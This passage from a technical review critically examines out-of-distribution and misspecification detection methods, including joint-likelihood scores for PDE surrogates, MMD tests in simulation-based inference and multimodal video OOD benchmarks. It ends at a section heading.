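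They also left out the sine flows when setting the thresholds, because they knew the errors on those flows remained large. A laboratory would likewise have to check for badly learned examples, because including them would make both the score threshold and the definition of a large error more lenient.

A model trained on maps of South America from 2016 to 2021 predicted humidity 12 hours ahead in 2023. The detector accepted most South American maps but flagged most from Australia and Oceania and all from Africa and Asia, where the model's errors were larger. However, maps of another continent may be easy to recognise without looking at the prediction. The test also doesn't cover record weather in the training region.

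In the brain experiment, the model outlined tumours in MRI scans. It was trained on one type of scan of aggressive tumours, and the tests added slower-growing tumours, another type of scan and side views of the brain. Raonić and colleagues write that the detector flagged nearly all of the completely wrong outlines, such as those that missed the tumour entirely, but the figure in their table is 74.3%. They used a stricter threshold here, 0.25 standard deviations below the median, which they chose after comparing results on these same scans.

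Most of a scan is background, and a diffusion model trained on unaltered scans gave its highest scores mainly to predictions with no tumour, even when one was present. Replacing the background with weak noise during training prevented this. A prediction with no tumour resembles a blank image, for which an ordinary density score can be misleading, so scoring the prediction together with the input does not remove the general faults of likelihood.

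### When one class is scarce

Raonić and colleagues also tested the score on CIFAR-10. They kept about 4,500 training images for each of nine classes but only 10% of the truck images. To pair each image with a prediction, they added a fourth channel to its three colour channels. Each pixel in this channel holds a class label drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities, so nearly all the pixels share one label when the prediction is confident, and the labels are mixed when it is uncertain.

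Across the ten classes, average likelihood rose roughly in line with accuracy. Trucks, which were rare in training, had the lowest accuracy, as expected. Cats had a full share of training images, but the classifier labelled fewer than 60% of them correctly, and they received low scores. Because the training set included some trucks, this does not test the detection of new classes. A trend across ten class averages also doesn't show how well the score ranks individual images.

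The trend depended on the random labels. When every pixel held the most likely label instead, it disappeared and house numbers scored higher than CIFAR-10 images, the same failure Nalisnick and colleagues had found with input density. With random labels, house numbers no longer scored higher, but the two sets' scores still overlapped clearly. They separated better when Raonić and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly and with at least 90% confidence. In practice, a user can check the confidence but not whether the label is correct.

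### Dropout and ensembles

Another way to judge a prediction is to measure how much it varies. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network. If it stays on during prediction, repeated runs give different predictions, and their spread can serve as a score. On the waves, plain dropout had an AUROC of 0.526 with 32 runs and 0.642 with two. Rate-In, which adapts the dropout rates to each input, reached 0.816. The joint likelihood had an AUROC of 0.955 for a regression model retrained with dropout.

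According to *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026), plain dropout typically needs its scale tuned case by case. But poor scaling does not explain the weak result on the waves, because multiplying every spread by the same factor would not change the AUROC.

Raonić and colleagues did not test a stronger baseline, the deep ensemble, which scores an input by how much separately trained networks disagree. *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (2024) compared uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, on the heat equation, with a parameter between 1 and 5 in training and between 7 and 8 in a test. Most methods gave uncertainty ranges that missed the true solution, but the ensemble's uncertainty remained correlated with its errors.

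Variation between predictions can also reflect how hard the task is. In *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (2025), a network's uncertainty rose for inputs with finer detail than any in training, where its errors also grew, but not for inputs smoother than any in training, which it predicted well. A score based on the prediction's uncertainty can therefore accept harmless OOD inputs, as the joint likelihood did with the unseen flows.

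Dropout and ensembles are not guaranteed to give higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, because neither compares the input with the training data. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, note that ensemble members that have learned nearly the same function will agree even when they are all wrong. They compared dropout, a five-member ensemble and a Gaussian process, which uses distances between learned features, on the airflow around cars. All three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. Across their wider tests, which also included aircraft wing sections and car crashes, the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the metric.

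Their car data also show why it matters whether a method detects shift or error. The networks were trained only on fastbacks, which have a continuously sloping rear. A reference network's relative error in surface pressure was 23.1% on new fastbacks, 23.5% on notchbacks and 30.4% on estate cars. Notchbacks and estate cars were both OOD, but only estate cars had clearly larger errors.

### Other checks on a prediction

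No independent group appears to have published a test of the joint likelihood. *TASTE* (2026) proposes a different score that also depends on the task. It combines the deployed model's sensitivity to its input with a learned gradient of the training data's log density. Its guarantees apply to whole populations, so the score may still miss individual unreliable inputs.

Raonić and colleagues call their score a certificate, although they describe it as a step towards a verifiable one. When the equations are known, a much stronger certificate is sometimes possible. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for the electrical impedance of an electrode touching heart tissue. The network predicts a voltage field with the correct values at the boundaries and a current that conserves charge exactly. The energy of the voltage field gives a lower bound on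 the impedance, and the energy of the current gives an upper bound. A separate program checks that the fields meet these conditions and computes both bounds, accounting for rounding errors.

Because the bounds follow from the physics, they hold wherever the input lies. Dovelos tested networks that combine a few basic fields computed from training solutions. The resulting intervals were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.27–25% wide outside it, and all contained the true impedance. Dovelos also calibrated 90% conformal intervals on held-out examples from the training range, and these contained the true impedance in 17 of 18 tests inside the range and none of the 14 outside it. Raonić and colleagues suggest conformal methods as a more formal way to set their threshold, but the guarantee would likewise apply only to inputs like the calibration examples.

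The physical bounds can also be too wide to be useful. For networks that predicted the value at every grid point freely, the intervals were more than 100 times the impedance. The typical voltage error in one test was only 0.36 millivolts, but small errors between closely spaced grid points created large false electric fields. Dovelos tested a single linear, steady problem with fully specified equations. The humidity forecasts cannot currently be certified this way, because the model receives no wind, temperature or boundary conditions, and humidity maps alone do not determine what happens next.

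## Testing whether an observation could have come from the simulator

The guaranteed bounds on electrical impedance assume that the equations describe the tissue correctly. Many scientists can't assume this about their simulators, which they run with guessed parameters to find values that fit an observation. If no values fit, the inferred ones may be meaningless, so a detector has to test whether the simulator could have produced the observation.

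### How a network learns to invert a simulator

In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a thrown ball. Their simulator takes an angle and returns a distance, which also depends on wind and measurement error. As in the reaction-time example, they train a network on simulated pairs, here 1,000 angles drawn from a prior and the resulting distances. Given a distance x, the network returns a posterior q(θ|x) over the angle θ. Training minimises the average of −log q(θ|x), so the network learns to give high probability to the angle used in each simulated throw. For a distance of 13 m, the posterior covers two ranges of angles, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there.

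This approach is called simulation-based inference, or neural posterior estimation when the network outputs the posterior directly. It requires a simulator but no formula for the likelihood p(x|θ), the probability of the data given the parameters. Once trained, the network computes the posterior for each new observation in milliseconds.

Now suppose someone records a throw of 60 m because the ball rolled downhill. No angle in the simulator gives 60 m, but the network still returns a distribution over angles, without a warning. Such answers can be very bad. In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) gave contaminated data to a network trained on a simulator of animal populations, and its posterior moved outside the range that the prior allowed. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) also gives wrong answers when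 the simulator is wrong, but *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that they remain interpretable, because as data accumulate, MCMC settles on the parameters that bring the simulator closest to the real process.

An out-of-distribution observation is evidence against the simulator, but not proof. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists another possible cause: a prior that gives little probability to the right parameters, even though the physics could be correct. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) states that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. Given enough data, a sufficiently sensitive test will therefore reject any simulator, so users also need to know whether the misspecification is large enough to distort the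 posterior.

### Measuring the gap

Schmitt and colleagues split the network in two. A summary network h compresses the data into a short vector, and an inference network turns that vector into a posterior. They train both together with an extra term in the loss:

loss = average of −log q(θ|h(x)) + γ · MMD²(simulated summaries, standard Gaussian)

The extra term pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian, and γ sets its weight. A real observation whose summary falls far from this Gaussian is then recognizable as unlike the simulated data. In the paper's experiments, the extra term did not limit the quality of the posteriors.

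MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two distributions P and Q using samples from each:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(z, w)]

Here, z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is k(z, w) = exp(−|z − w|²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If P and Q are the same, a draw from P is, on average, as similar to a draw from Q as to another draw from P, so the MMD is 0. Schmitt and colleagues use a sum of such kernels with different widths.

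With this kernel and a single summary number w, one real observation scores 1.58 − 1.41 exp(−w²/4) against a very large set of simulations. The score is 0.16 at w = 0 and 1.43 at w = 3. To set the threshold, the user repeatedly simulates new datasets the same size as the real one, scores them in the same way and takes the 95th percentile of the scores. For one observation, the threshold is 1.04, which is the score at w = ±1.96, and the false alarm rate is 5%.

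The score of a single observation depends only on how many simulated summaries lie near it, so the test amounts to a density estimate in summary space. Testing many observations together can reveal mismatches that testing each one alone would miss. Suppose that 100 real datasets all have summaries of almost exactly 0. Each looks ordinary alone, but their joint score is still 0.16, while 100 simulated datasets would average about 0.004, so the test rejects the match. The simulator may still be correct, since 100 nearly identical patients would produce the same result if the prior covered a much more varied population. Schmitt and colleagues deliberately count such a mismatched prior as misspecification too.

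Some fields can't collect more observations. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* concerns cosmological analyses with a single observed sample, where a test can't gain statistical power from a large batch.

### From reaction times to COVID-19

In the reaction-time experiment, Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the responses in each dataset with fast guesses, slow responses or both. They compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC, again using MMD, and scored 100 datasets at a time against 1,000 uncontaminated ones.

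| Contamination | Median error of the posterior | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The score rises with the error, which supports using the score as a warning about the posterior. But each score describes a batch of 100 datasets, so the table doesn't show how well the test would identify one unreliable participant.

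Another experiment simulated tumour tissue and summarised it by the numbers of cancer and surrounding cells and the distances between them. The test data mimicked the death of cells in the tumour's core, which the simulator left out. Schmitt and colleagues report the test's power (the share of mismatches it detects) at only one severity, where it was essentially 100%.

They also tried the test on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using 192 summary statistics. They removed one part of the model at a time and measured how often the test flagged the resulting time series as not coming from the full model.

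| Part removed | One series | Two series | Five series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | about 100% |
| How cases are observed | 78.9% | 80.4% | about 100% |
| The "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | about 100% |

The rates for one series are hard to reconcile with the scores published with them. The third group's scores are slightly higher than the first group's, so a threshold low enough to catch 99.8% of the first group should also catch nearly all of the third. The rates for five series are more convincing, but a country has only one epidemic curve.

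Schmitt and colleagues tested the real German data from 1 March to 21 April 2020. The score was well below the threshold, so they concluded that the model was well-specified for that period. This conclusion is too strong for a single series because, by their estimate, the test would miss 37% of series from a model without carriers, and it may miss other differences more often.

A final experiment used a generative network as a simulator of handwritten digits and trained a second network to infer the writing style. The second network was trained on digits 0 to 4, and its typical error was 0.109 on those digits and 0.75 to 0.99 on digits 5 to 9. The mismatch score rose from 0.02 on the familiar digits to between 3.5 and 5.7 on the new ones, so new digits were easy to detect. However, 9 had the highest score and the smallest error of the new digits. When the network also received the digit's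 label, exaggerated styles of familiar digits scored only 0.165 despite an error of 0.896. A high score here was a good reason to distrust the posterior, but the size of the score didn't reliably indicate how wrong the posterior was.

### What the summary leaves out

The test's main weakness is that a summary can discard the feature in which reality and the simulator differ. Schmitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulator that draws two means from standard Gaussians and scatters 100 points around them with a variance of 1. Two summary numbers, essentially the sample means, are enough to infer the two means. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong variance and contaminating noise. It detected all three problems with four summaries.

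The variance of the points is hard to detect because it barely changes the summaries. Across datasets, each sample mean has a variance of 1.01, of which 1 comes from the prior and 1/100 from the scatter of the points. If the real points have a variance of 4 instead of 1, this rises only to 1.04.

Schmitt and colleagues found that the posterior error grew less with two summaries than with four, because the extra summaries gave the inference network unfamiliar values. They suggest using many summaries to detect gaps and few for robust estimates. But even a difference that doesn't show up in the summaries can make the error bars wrong. In the example above, the network would report a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each mean, as it learned from the simulator, while the sample mean scatters by 0.2. Its 95% intervals would contain the true value only about two thirds of the time, and the two-summary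 test would give little sign of the problem.

Huang and colleagues conclude that misspecification depends on the choice of summaries as well as the simulator. A Gaussian model can reproduce the mean and variance of lopsided data but not their skewness, so it is misspecified if the summaries include skewness but not if they are only the mean and variance. Passing the test therefore means only that the simulator can reproduce the chosen summaries.

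The choice of score matters too. Huang and colleagues compared two scores on the Ricker model of animal populations and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which describes a noisy quantity pulled back towards a long-run level. They trained on 1,000 simulated datasets, each summarised by four numbers, and tested on 1,000 more, half of them contaminated. A two-component Gaussian mixture had a higher AUROC than an MMD score on both models. Both scores beat a baseline that measured how far the posterior had moved from the true parameters, which a user wouldn't know in practice.

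This was not a direct comparison with the test of Schmitt and colleagues, because Huang and colleagues used ordinary summaries, without the extra loss term that makes them Gaussian. Their kernel also had the same width in all directions, whereas a mixture can adapt to summaries that are correlated or unevenly spread. That may explain the mixture's advantage, which could shrink for summaries that already follow a spherical Gaussian.

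### Modelling the mismatch as well as flagging it

When a test flags an observation, the scientist still has no usable posterior for it. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) adds a model of the error between the simulator's output and the instrument's recording. Each summary statistic, standardised to a standard deviation of 1, has a 50% prior probability of being misspecified. The error follows a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 if the statistic is well-specified, and a wide, heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.25 if it is misspecified.

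Suppose the other summaries determined exactly what value the simulator should have produced for one summary. If the observed value matched it, the probability that the summary is misspecified would be 3%. A gap of 0.03 between the two values would raise this to 74%, and a gap of 0.05 to more than 99.9%. In practice, the simulated value is unknown, so Ward and colleagues use MCMC to sample plausible "denoised" summaries, along with labels marking which summaries are misspecified. They then pass each denoised version through the posterior network and pool the resulting posteriors.

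One test used a simulated epidemic with weekend case counts lowered by 5% and the missing cases added to Monday. Of six summaries, the method flagged only the day-to-day correlation of infections as misspecified, which would point a scientist to the reporting delay. In the tumour simulator, it flagged the number of cancer cells. An MMD score alone wouldn't have shown which summary was misspecified in either case.

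The method provided little information when noise affected ten unrelated outputs. If a summary lies well inside the simulated range and no other summary constrains it, the narrow and wide error models fit it about equally well, and its probability stays near 50%. There can also be clear evidence of a mismatch without a clear indication of which summary is responsible, for instance when the simulator can reproduce either of two summaries but not both at once.

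Kelly, Nott and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference*, apply a similar idea to networks that learn the likelihood instead of the posterior. They give each observed summary an adjustable shift γⱼ and infer the shifts together with the parameters:

p(θ, γ | s) ∝ q(s − γ | θ) p(θ) p(γ)

Here, s is the vector of observed summaries, q is the learned likelihood and p(γ) is a prior on the shifts γ, peaked at zero. If the simulator can reproduce a summary, the posterior of its shift looks like the prior. If it can't, the posterior moves away from zero, which identifies the mismatched summary.

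In one example from Kelly and colleagues, the assumed model for a time series has a variance of 1 + θ², which can never be less than 1, but the observed variance was 0.013. The ordinary method gave an overconfident posterior around the wrong value of θ. The robust method shifted the variance and centred its posterior on θ = 0, the value that brings the simulator closest to the data. It took about 20 minutes, compared with 10 for the ordinary method. On two other examples, the robust method's posteriors could still be overconfident.

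Huang and colleagues instead change the summaries. They add the MMD between the observed and simulated summaries to the training loss, so the network favours features that the simulator can reproduce. With 10% contamination in the Ricker model, the typical parameter error was 2.19, compared with 7.86 for the ordinary network and 5.51 for the method of Ward and colleagues. However, the network needs retraining for each new observation. The new summaries also hide the mismatch, so a user has to run the detection test first, on ordinary summaries.

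All these corrections need some assumption about the error. Ward and colleagues assume that it doesn't depend on the parameters. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) assumes that the corruption leaves the parameters' physical meaning intact, and points out that the size of the gap doesn't determine whether a meaningful correction is possible. Weekend reporting delays fit that assumption, but if a simulator leaves out a route of infection, its infection rate may not correspond to anything in the real epidemic.

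### Simpler checks and importance sampling

Deistler and colleagues recommend several checks, two of which are done before training an inference network. The first is a prior predictive check, in which the user plots the range of each summary statistic across the simulations and sees whether the observation falls inside it. This is quick, but it can miss an observation whose values are each within range but could not occur together in the simulator. The second check is more thorough and scores the observation with a density model fitted to the simulations.

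After inference, a posterior predictive check draws parameters from the posterior, simulates data from them and compares the results with the observation. A poor match can mean that the simulator is wrong or that the network is badly trained, and the check doesn't distinguish between the two. A good match isn't conclusive either, since a posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting parameter value could pass. Coverage checks measure how often the posterior's intervals contain the true parameters. They use simulated data, so they test the network but can't reveal a gap between the simulator and reality.

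Importance sampling can separate the two kinds of failure when the user can compute the likelihood. Each parameter draw θᵢ from the network gets a weight

wᵢ = p(θᵢ) p(x|θᵢ) / q(θᵢ|x)

The average weight estimates the evidence p(x), the density that the simulator and prior together give the observation. The effective number of draws, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², uses the spread of the weights to show how good the network's posterior is. Four draws with weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 count as almost four. Weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 3.97 have the same average but count as about one, so the evidence estimate depends almost entirely on one draw. If the effective number is high and the evidence is much lower than for simulated observations, the problem is more likely to be in the simulator or prior than in the network. But the evidence is a density, so an unusually quiet recording can have high evidence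 without being typical.

This check suits gravitational-wave astronomy because astronomers can often write down a distribution for the detector noise. Deistler and colleagues include a simplified example in which a network infers the masses of two merging black holes. They simulated 75,000 signals at two detectors, each with 8,192 time points, and compressed each pair of signals to 32 numbers. The posteriors passed the predictive and coverage checks. They skipped the check for misspecification because all the test signals came from the simulator. The example therefore shows that the network inverts its simulator well, but not how it would handle a real signal that overlaps with a burst of noise absent from the simulations.

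### Simulators that produce several data types

None of these experiments uses a simulator that produces more than one type of data, such as an image and a spectrum of the same galaxy. The misspecification probabilities of Ward and colleagues come closest to a test for each data type, because a user could group the summaries by type and see which group is misspecified. One could also train a separate summary network for each type and run the MMD test on each, with stricter thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

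Testing the image and spectrum separately would miss a simulator that can match each one, but only with different parameters. For example, the image might require a young galaxy and the spectrum an old one. The user would also need to test the combined summaries or compare the posteriors inferred from each data type. If those posteriors barely overlap, either the simulator does not model the galaxy correctly or the image and spectrum belong to different galaxies.

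## Whether several data types detect more than one

A joint detector can catch mismatches between data types that separate detectors miss, but it can also miss a fault in a small data type when a large one dominates the input. To find out which effect matters more, researchers need to run both kinds of detector on the same inputs. The main benchmark for such tests uses short video clips of actions such as running and pouring, so it provides only indirect evidence about scientific data.

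Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the *MultiOOD* benchmark from five existing video datasets. A network has to name the action in each clip from the video frames, the optical flow and, where available, the sound. Optical flow records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.

| Dataset | Content | Clips | Classes | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Kitchen tasks, filmed by the person doing them | 4,871 | 8 | Yes |
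| HAC | Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 3,381 | 7 | Yes |
| HMDB51 | Clips from films and YouTube | 6,766 | 51 | No |
| UCF101 | Clips from YouTube | 13,320 | 101 | No |
| Kinetics-600 (part) | Clips from YouTube | 57,205 | 229 | Yes |

In the near-OOD tests, a network trains on about half the classes of one dataset, and the remaining classes are OOD. In the far-OOD tests, it trains on HMDB51 or Kinetics-600, and the OOD clips come from the other four datasets, excluding any actions that also occur in the training data. Every OOD clip therefore shows a new kind of action, and the benchmark doesn't test footage from broken cameras or clips with the wrong soundtrack.

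Software computes optical flow from the video frames, so it is also not an independent measurement. A fault in the frames carries over into the flow, and the two always come from the same video. If adding flow improves detection, it does so by making motion easier for a network to use, not by adding evidence from a second instrument.

### Video, optical flow or both

The most useful comparison uses HMDB51, with 25 classes for training and 26 as OOD. Dong and colleagues tested four scores: one from video alone, one from optical flow alone, a weighted average of those two, and one from a fused network that classifies the combined features. The table gives the FPR95 of each.

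| Score | Video alone | Flow alone | Separate scores averaged | Fused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.8% | 70.4% | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Energy | 64.1% | 71.5% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 51.2% | 90.0% | 52.1% | 40.3% |

The fused network beats video alone by 11 to 21 percentage points and the averaged scores by 6 to 12, even though Dong and colleagues tried nine weightings for the averages and reported the best one. With Mahalanobis, averaging was slightly worse than video alone because the flow score was nearly useless and every weighting included it.

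However, a second score on the same data type helped about as much as a second data type. Averaging softmax and Mahalanobis scores on video alone, again with the best weighting, gave an FPR95 of 41.6%, lower than the fused network's with softmax or energy. ViM is the fairer comparison because it also combines features with outputs, and it reached 36.8% on the fused network. On that comparison, adding flow lowers FPR95 by about 5 points instead of 11 to 21. A laboratory with one instrument may therefore get much of the benefit by scoring its data in two ways.

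The fused network may also just be a better classifier. Dong and colleagues don't report how accurately the video-only and flow-only networks classified these clips, so we can't tell from this test whether fusion improves detection specifically or features in general.

### Training the data types to disagree

Dong and colleagues gave each data type its own classifier alongside the fused one, and compared the class probabilities from video and flow. They summed the absolute differences over all classes, which gives 0 for identical predictions and 2 for completely different ones. For example, probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) differ by 1.4. On HMDB51, the average difference was 0.63 for in-distribution clips and 1.42 for OOD clips. Both classifiers were trained on the same labels for known actions, but nothing in training made them agree on unknown ones.

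Their training method, Agree-to-Disagree, tries to widen this gap using only in-distribution clips. For each clip, it removes the probability of the correct class from both predictions and measures the Hellinger distance between the remaining probabilities p and q:

D(p, q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The loss is the average classification loss of the three classifiers minus 0.5 × D. Suppose the two classifiers that D compares both give the correct class a probability of 0.8. If both assign the remaining 0.2 to the same wrong class, D is 0. If they assign it to different wrong classes, D is 0.45 and the loss is lower. The two classifiers therefore learn to agree on the correct class but rank different classes second.

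A second method, NP-Mix, creates artificial outliers. It averages the combined video and flow features in each class to get a prototype, then picks one of the two classes whose prototypes are nearest. It takes one clip from each of the two classes and mixes their features:

Z = λZ₁ + (1 − λ)Z₂

The weight λ is random but usually close to one half, so the outlier falls between the classes. Training then pushes the video and flow classifiers toward different, low-confidence predictions for the outlier. The outlier's video and flow parts come from the same two clips in the same proportions, so training never pairs the video of one clip with the flow of another.

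Together, the two methods lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 22.5% to 6.5% on UCF101 and from 43.4% to 36.4% on HMDB51. The gains were proportionally smaller on the harder near-OOD tests, from 76.7% to 67.9% on EPIC-Kitchens and from 68.8% to 63.7% on Kinetics-600. Two methods that force the data types to be more alike raised the FPR95 on HMDB51. Equalising the size of their features raised it to 55.6%, and training each to imitate the other raised it to 53.8%. Contrastive training, which also aligns the data types, lowered it to 39.7%.

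Training on both data types with these methods improved detection even when the detector used only video. With the energy score, the video classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.831 for a network trained only on video and 0.889 for the fused network. More than half of the gain therefore came from training, although the artificial outliers may account for some of it. An observatory could similarly benefit from spectra of its training objects, even if most new objects have only an image.

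### Scores that work on one dataset and fail on another

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of data types. The next table gives the near-OOD AUROC for fused video and flow, without the new training methods.

| Score | UCF101 | HMDB51 | EPIC-Kitchens | Kinetics-600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.957 | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.762 |
| Energy | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.683 | 0.755 |
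| Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.853 | 0.430 | 0.358 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.969 | 0.885 | 0.636 | 0.746 |
| ViM | 0.977 | 0.881 | 0.656 | 0.755 |

Mahalanobis beat both output scores on UCF101 and was worse than guessing on EPIC-Kitchens and Kinetics-600. Gutbrod and colleagues suggested that distances might work well on medical images because those tasks have few classes. The number of classes does not explain the results here, since Mahalanobis failed with 4 training classes on EPIC-Kitchens and with 129 on Kinetics-600. The networks classified known actions least accurately on those two datasets, at 71% and 80%, compared with 99% on UCF101. Poorly separated classes may make distances to the class means uninformative.

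Adding sound to video and flow had a similarly mixed effect. It raised the energy score's AUROC on both near-OOD tests that have sound, from 0.683 to 0.724 on EPIC-Kitchens and from 0.755 to 0.766 on Kinetics-600. But it lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.636 to 0.606 on EPIC-Kitchens and from 0.746 to 0.660 on Kinetics-600. The nearest-neighbour AUROC may have fallen because a plain distance counts uninformative sound features along with the rest, whereas a classifier can learn to give them little weight.

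Since no score works everywhere, Qin, Li and colleagues tried to predict which of nine detectors would work best on a new dataset (*M3OOD*, 2025). They described each dataset by features from a video network and by simple statistics, such as variance and the amount of motion. They then trained a regression model on past tests to predict how well each detector does on data of a given kind. Over 12 tests on the same five video datasets, the model's choices had a better average rank than those of ten other selection methods.

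The advantage was not statistically significant over two of the ten methods (p-values of 0.06 and 0.13). After a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, it would not be significant over two more, including the simple rule of always using the detector with the best past average. The tests were not fully independent of the training data. In one, the model chose detectors for UCF101 and EPIC-Kitchens after learning from tests that used clips from both datasets as OOD inputs. A laboratory would also need a collection of past tests on similar data, which few have.

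### Predicting the fused output from the separate ones

Agree-to-Disagree changes the training, but the detector applied afterwards is still an ordinary one, such as energy or ViM. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, tried using the difference between the video and flow predictions as the score instead. They found it a weak detector, even on networks trained to disagree.

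They compare the fused output with the separate ones instead. For each class c, they use held-out in-distribution clips to fit a linear formula that estimates the fused logit from the video and flow logits:

ẑ_c = w₀ + w₁ z_c(video) + w₂ z_c(flow)

For familiar inputs the estimate is very good, with a correlation of 0.998 on HMDB51. The score s is the distance between the class probabilities computed from ẑ and those the fused classifier gives. Suppose there are two classes, and the formula estimates fused logits of 3.4 and 0, which correspond to a probability of 0.97 for the first class. If the fused classifier also gives that class 0.97, the score is 0. If it gives 0.62, the probabilities differ by 0.35 for each class and the score is 0.49. The probabilities can differ because the fused classifier works from the features themselves, and unfamiliar features can affect it differently from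 the separate classifiers.

Using the score s instead of the difference between the video and flow predictions lowered the FPR95 by 9.9 points on the Kinetics-600 near-OOD test and by 16.0 points with HMDB51 as the far-OOD set. But s does not directly test whether the video and flow belong together. If all the classifiers are linear, the error in each estimated logit is the sum of a video term and a flow term, and neither term depends on which video is paired with which flow.

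The full detector adds a feature score r that is better suited to mismatches. Like Residual, it measures how far the combined features deviate in the directions that vary least in the training data. In the earlier example of two filters with a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the two brightnesses is such a direction, and a star at (2, −2) lies far out along it. The detector rescales both scores to the range of the logits and treats them as evidence for an extra "unfamiliar" class:

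g = (eˢ + eʳ) / (Σ_c exp z_c + eˢ + eʳ)

Here, z_c is the fused logit of class c, and a higher g means a more abnormal input.

Doorenbos and colleagues used networks trained with dynamic prototype updating (DPU), a successor to Agree-to-Disagree. DPU keeps a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and varies how strongly training pushes the data types to disagree. With Kinetics-600 as the training data, the new detector had an average far-OOD FPR95 of 39.7%, compared with 45.9% for the best existing score on the same networks. About 60% of the improvement came from one OOD dataset, UCF101, where the FPR95 fell from 52.6% to 37.6%. On the near-OOD tests, the average was 43.1%, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier method. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs on several of the datasets.

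The new score s also seems to contribute little to the full detector. When Doorenbos and colleagues removed it in two tests with networks trained on Kinetics-600, the FPR95 rose from 64.0% to 64.8% on the near-OOD test and from 41.6% to 41.7% with HAC as the far-OOD set. They don't report this comparison for UCF101, where the detector gained most. The feature score r may therefore be responsible for most of the improvement, and it also works on the features of a single data type.

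Their paper also has the clearest test of adding data types one by one. The training data were EPIC-Kitchens clips, the OOD clips came from Kinetics-600, and the method was the same throughout.

| Data types | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 15.4% | 0.970 |
| Optical flow | 28.9% | 0.934 |
| Sound | 48.5% | 0.867 |
| Video and flow | 12.8% | 0.972 |
| Video, flow and sound | 10.8% | 0.980 |

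Adding each data type improves detection, even though sound alone is a poor detector. Adding sound, which unlike the flow comes from a separate instrument, lowers the FPR95 by 2.0 points. But new actions in a different setting change the images, motion and sound at once, which favours combining them, whereas a fault in one instrument would leave the other data types unchanged.

Differences of a few points should be interpreted cautiously because results vary between training runs. When Doorenbos and colleagues retrained the earlier methods three times each, the averages were mostly close to the published ones, but the results for individual datasets were not. One DPU detector trained on HMDB51 had an FPR95 of 7.2% in the original publication and 19.3% in the new runs, with Kinetics-600 as the OOD set. On the near-OOD tests, DPU was 1.2 points ahead of Agree-to-Disagree in the published averages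 but 0.6 points behind in the new ones.

### When the familiar actions look different

Another benchmark, MMDG-Bench, tests networks whose familiar inputs also change in appearance. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to compare nine ways of training networks on several data types. They trained the networks on video and sound from two of HAC's three groups (humans, animals and cartoon figures), tested them on the third, and used EPIC-Kitchens clips as the OOD inputs. They also measured how well each network's scores separated its correct classifications from its errors.

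The training methods ranked differently on error detection and OOD detection. CMRF had the lowest AUROC for detecting errors, 0.790, but the second-highest for detecting OOD clips, 0.595. MOOSA accepted the fewest errors at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct classifications, but had the second-lowest OOD AUROC, 0.554. SimMMDG had the highest AUROC on both tasks, but a user who wants to catch wrong answers still can't choose a method by its OOD results.

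When cartoon figures were the unseen group, all nine methods had an OOD AUROC below 0.5, even with both video and sound. They scored familiar actions performed by cartoons as more abnormal than unfamiliar actions in real kitchens. MMDG-Bench counts this as failure because it treats a change in appearance as in-distribution. For a scientist who also wants to detect such changes, flagging the cartoons would be correct, but accepting the kitchen clips would still be an error.

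Adding data types did not reliably improve classification either. On HAC, adding sound to video and flow raised accuracy for five of the nine methods and lowered it for the other four, including training without any special method.

### Tests with separate instruments

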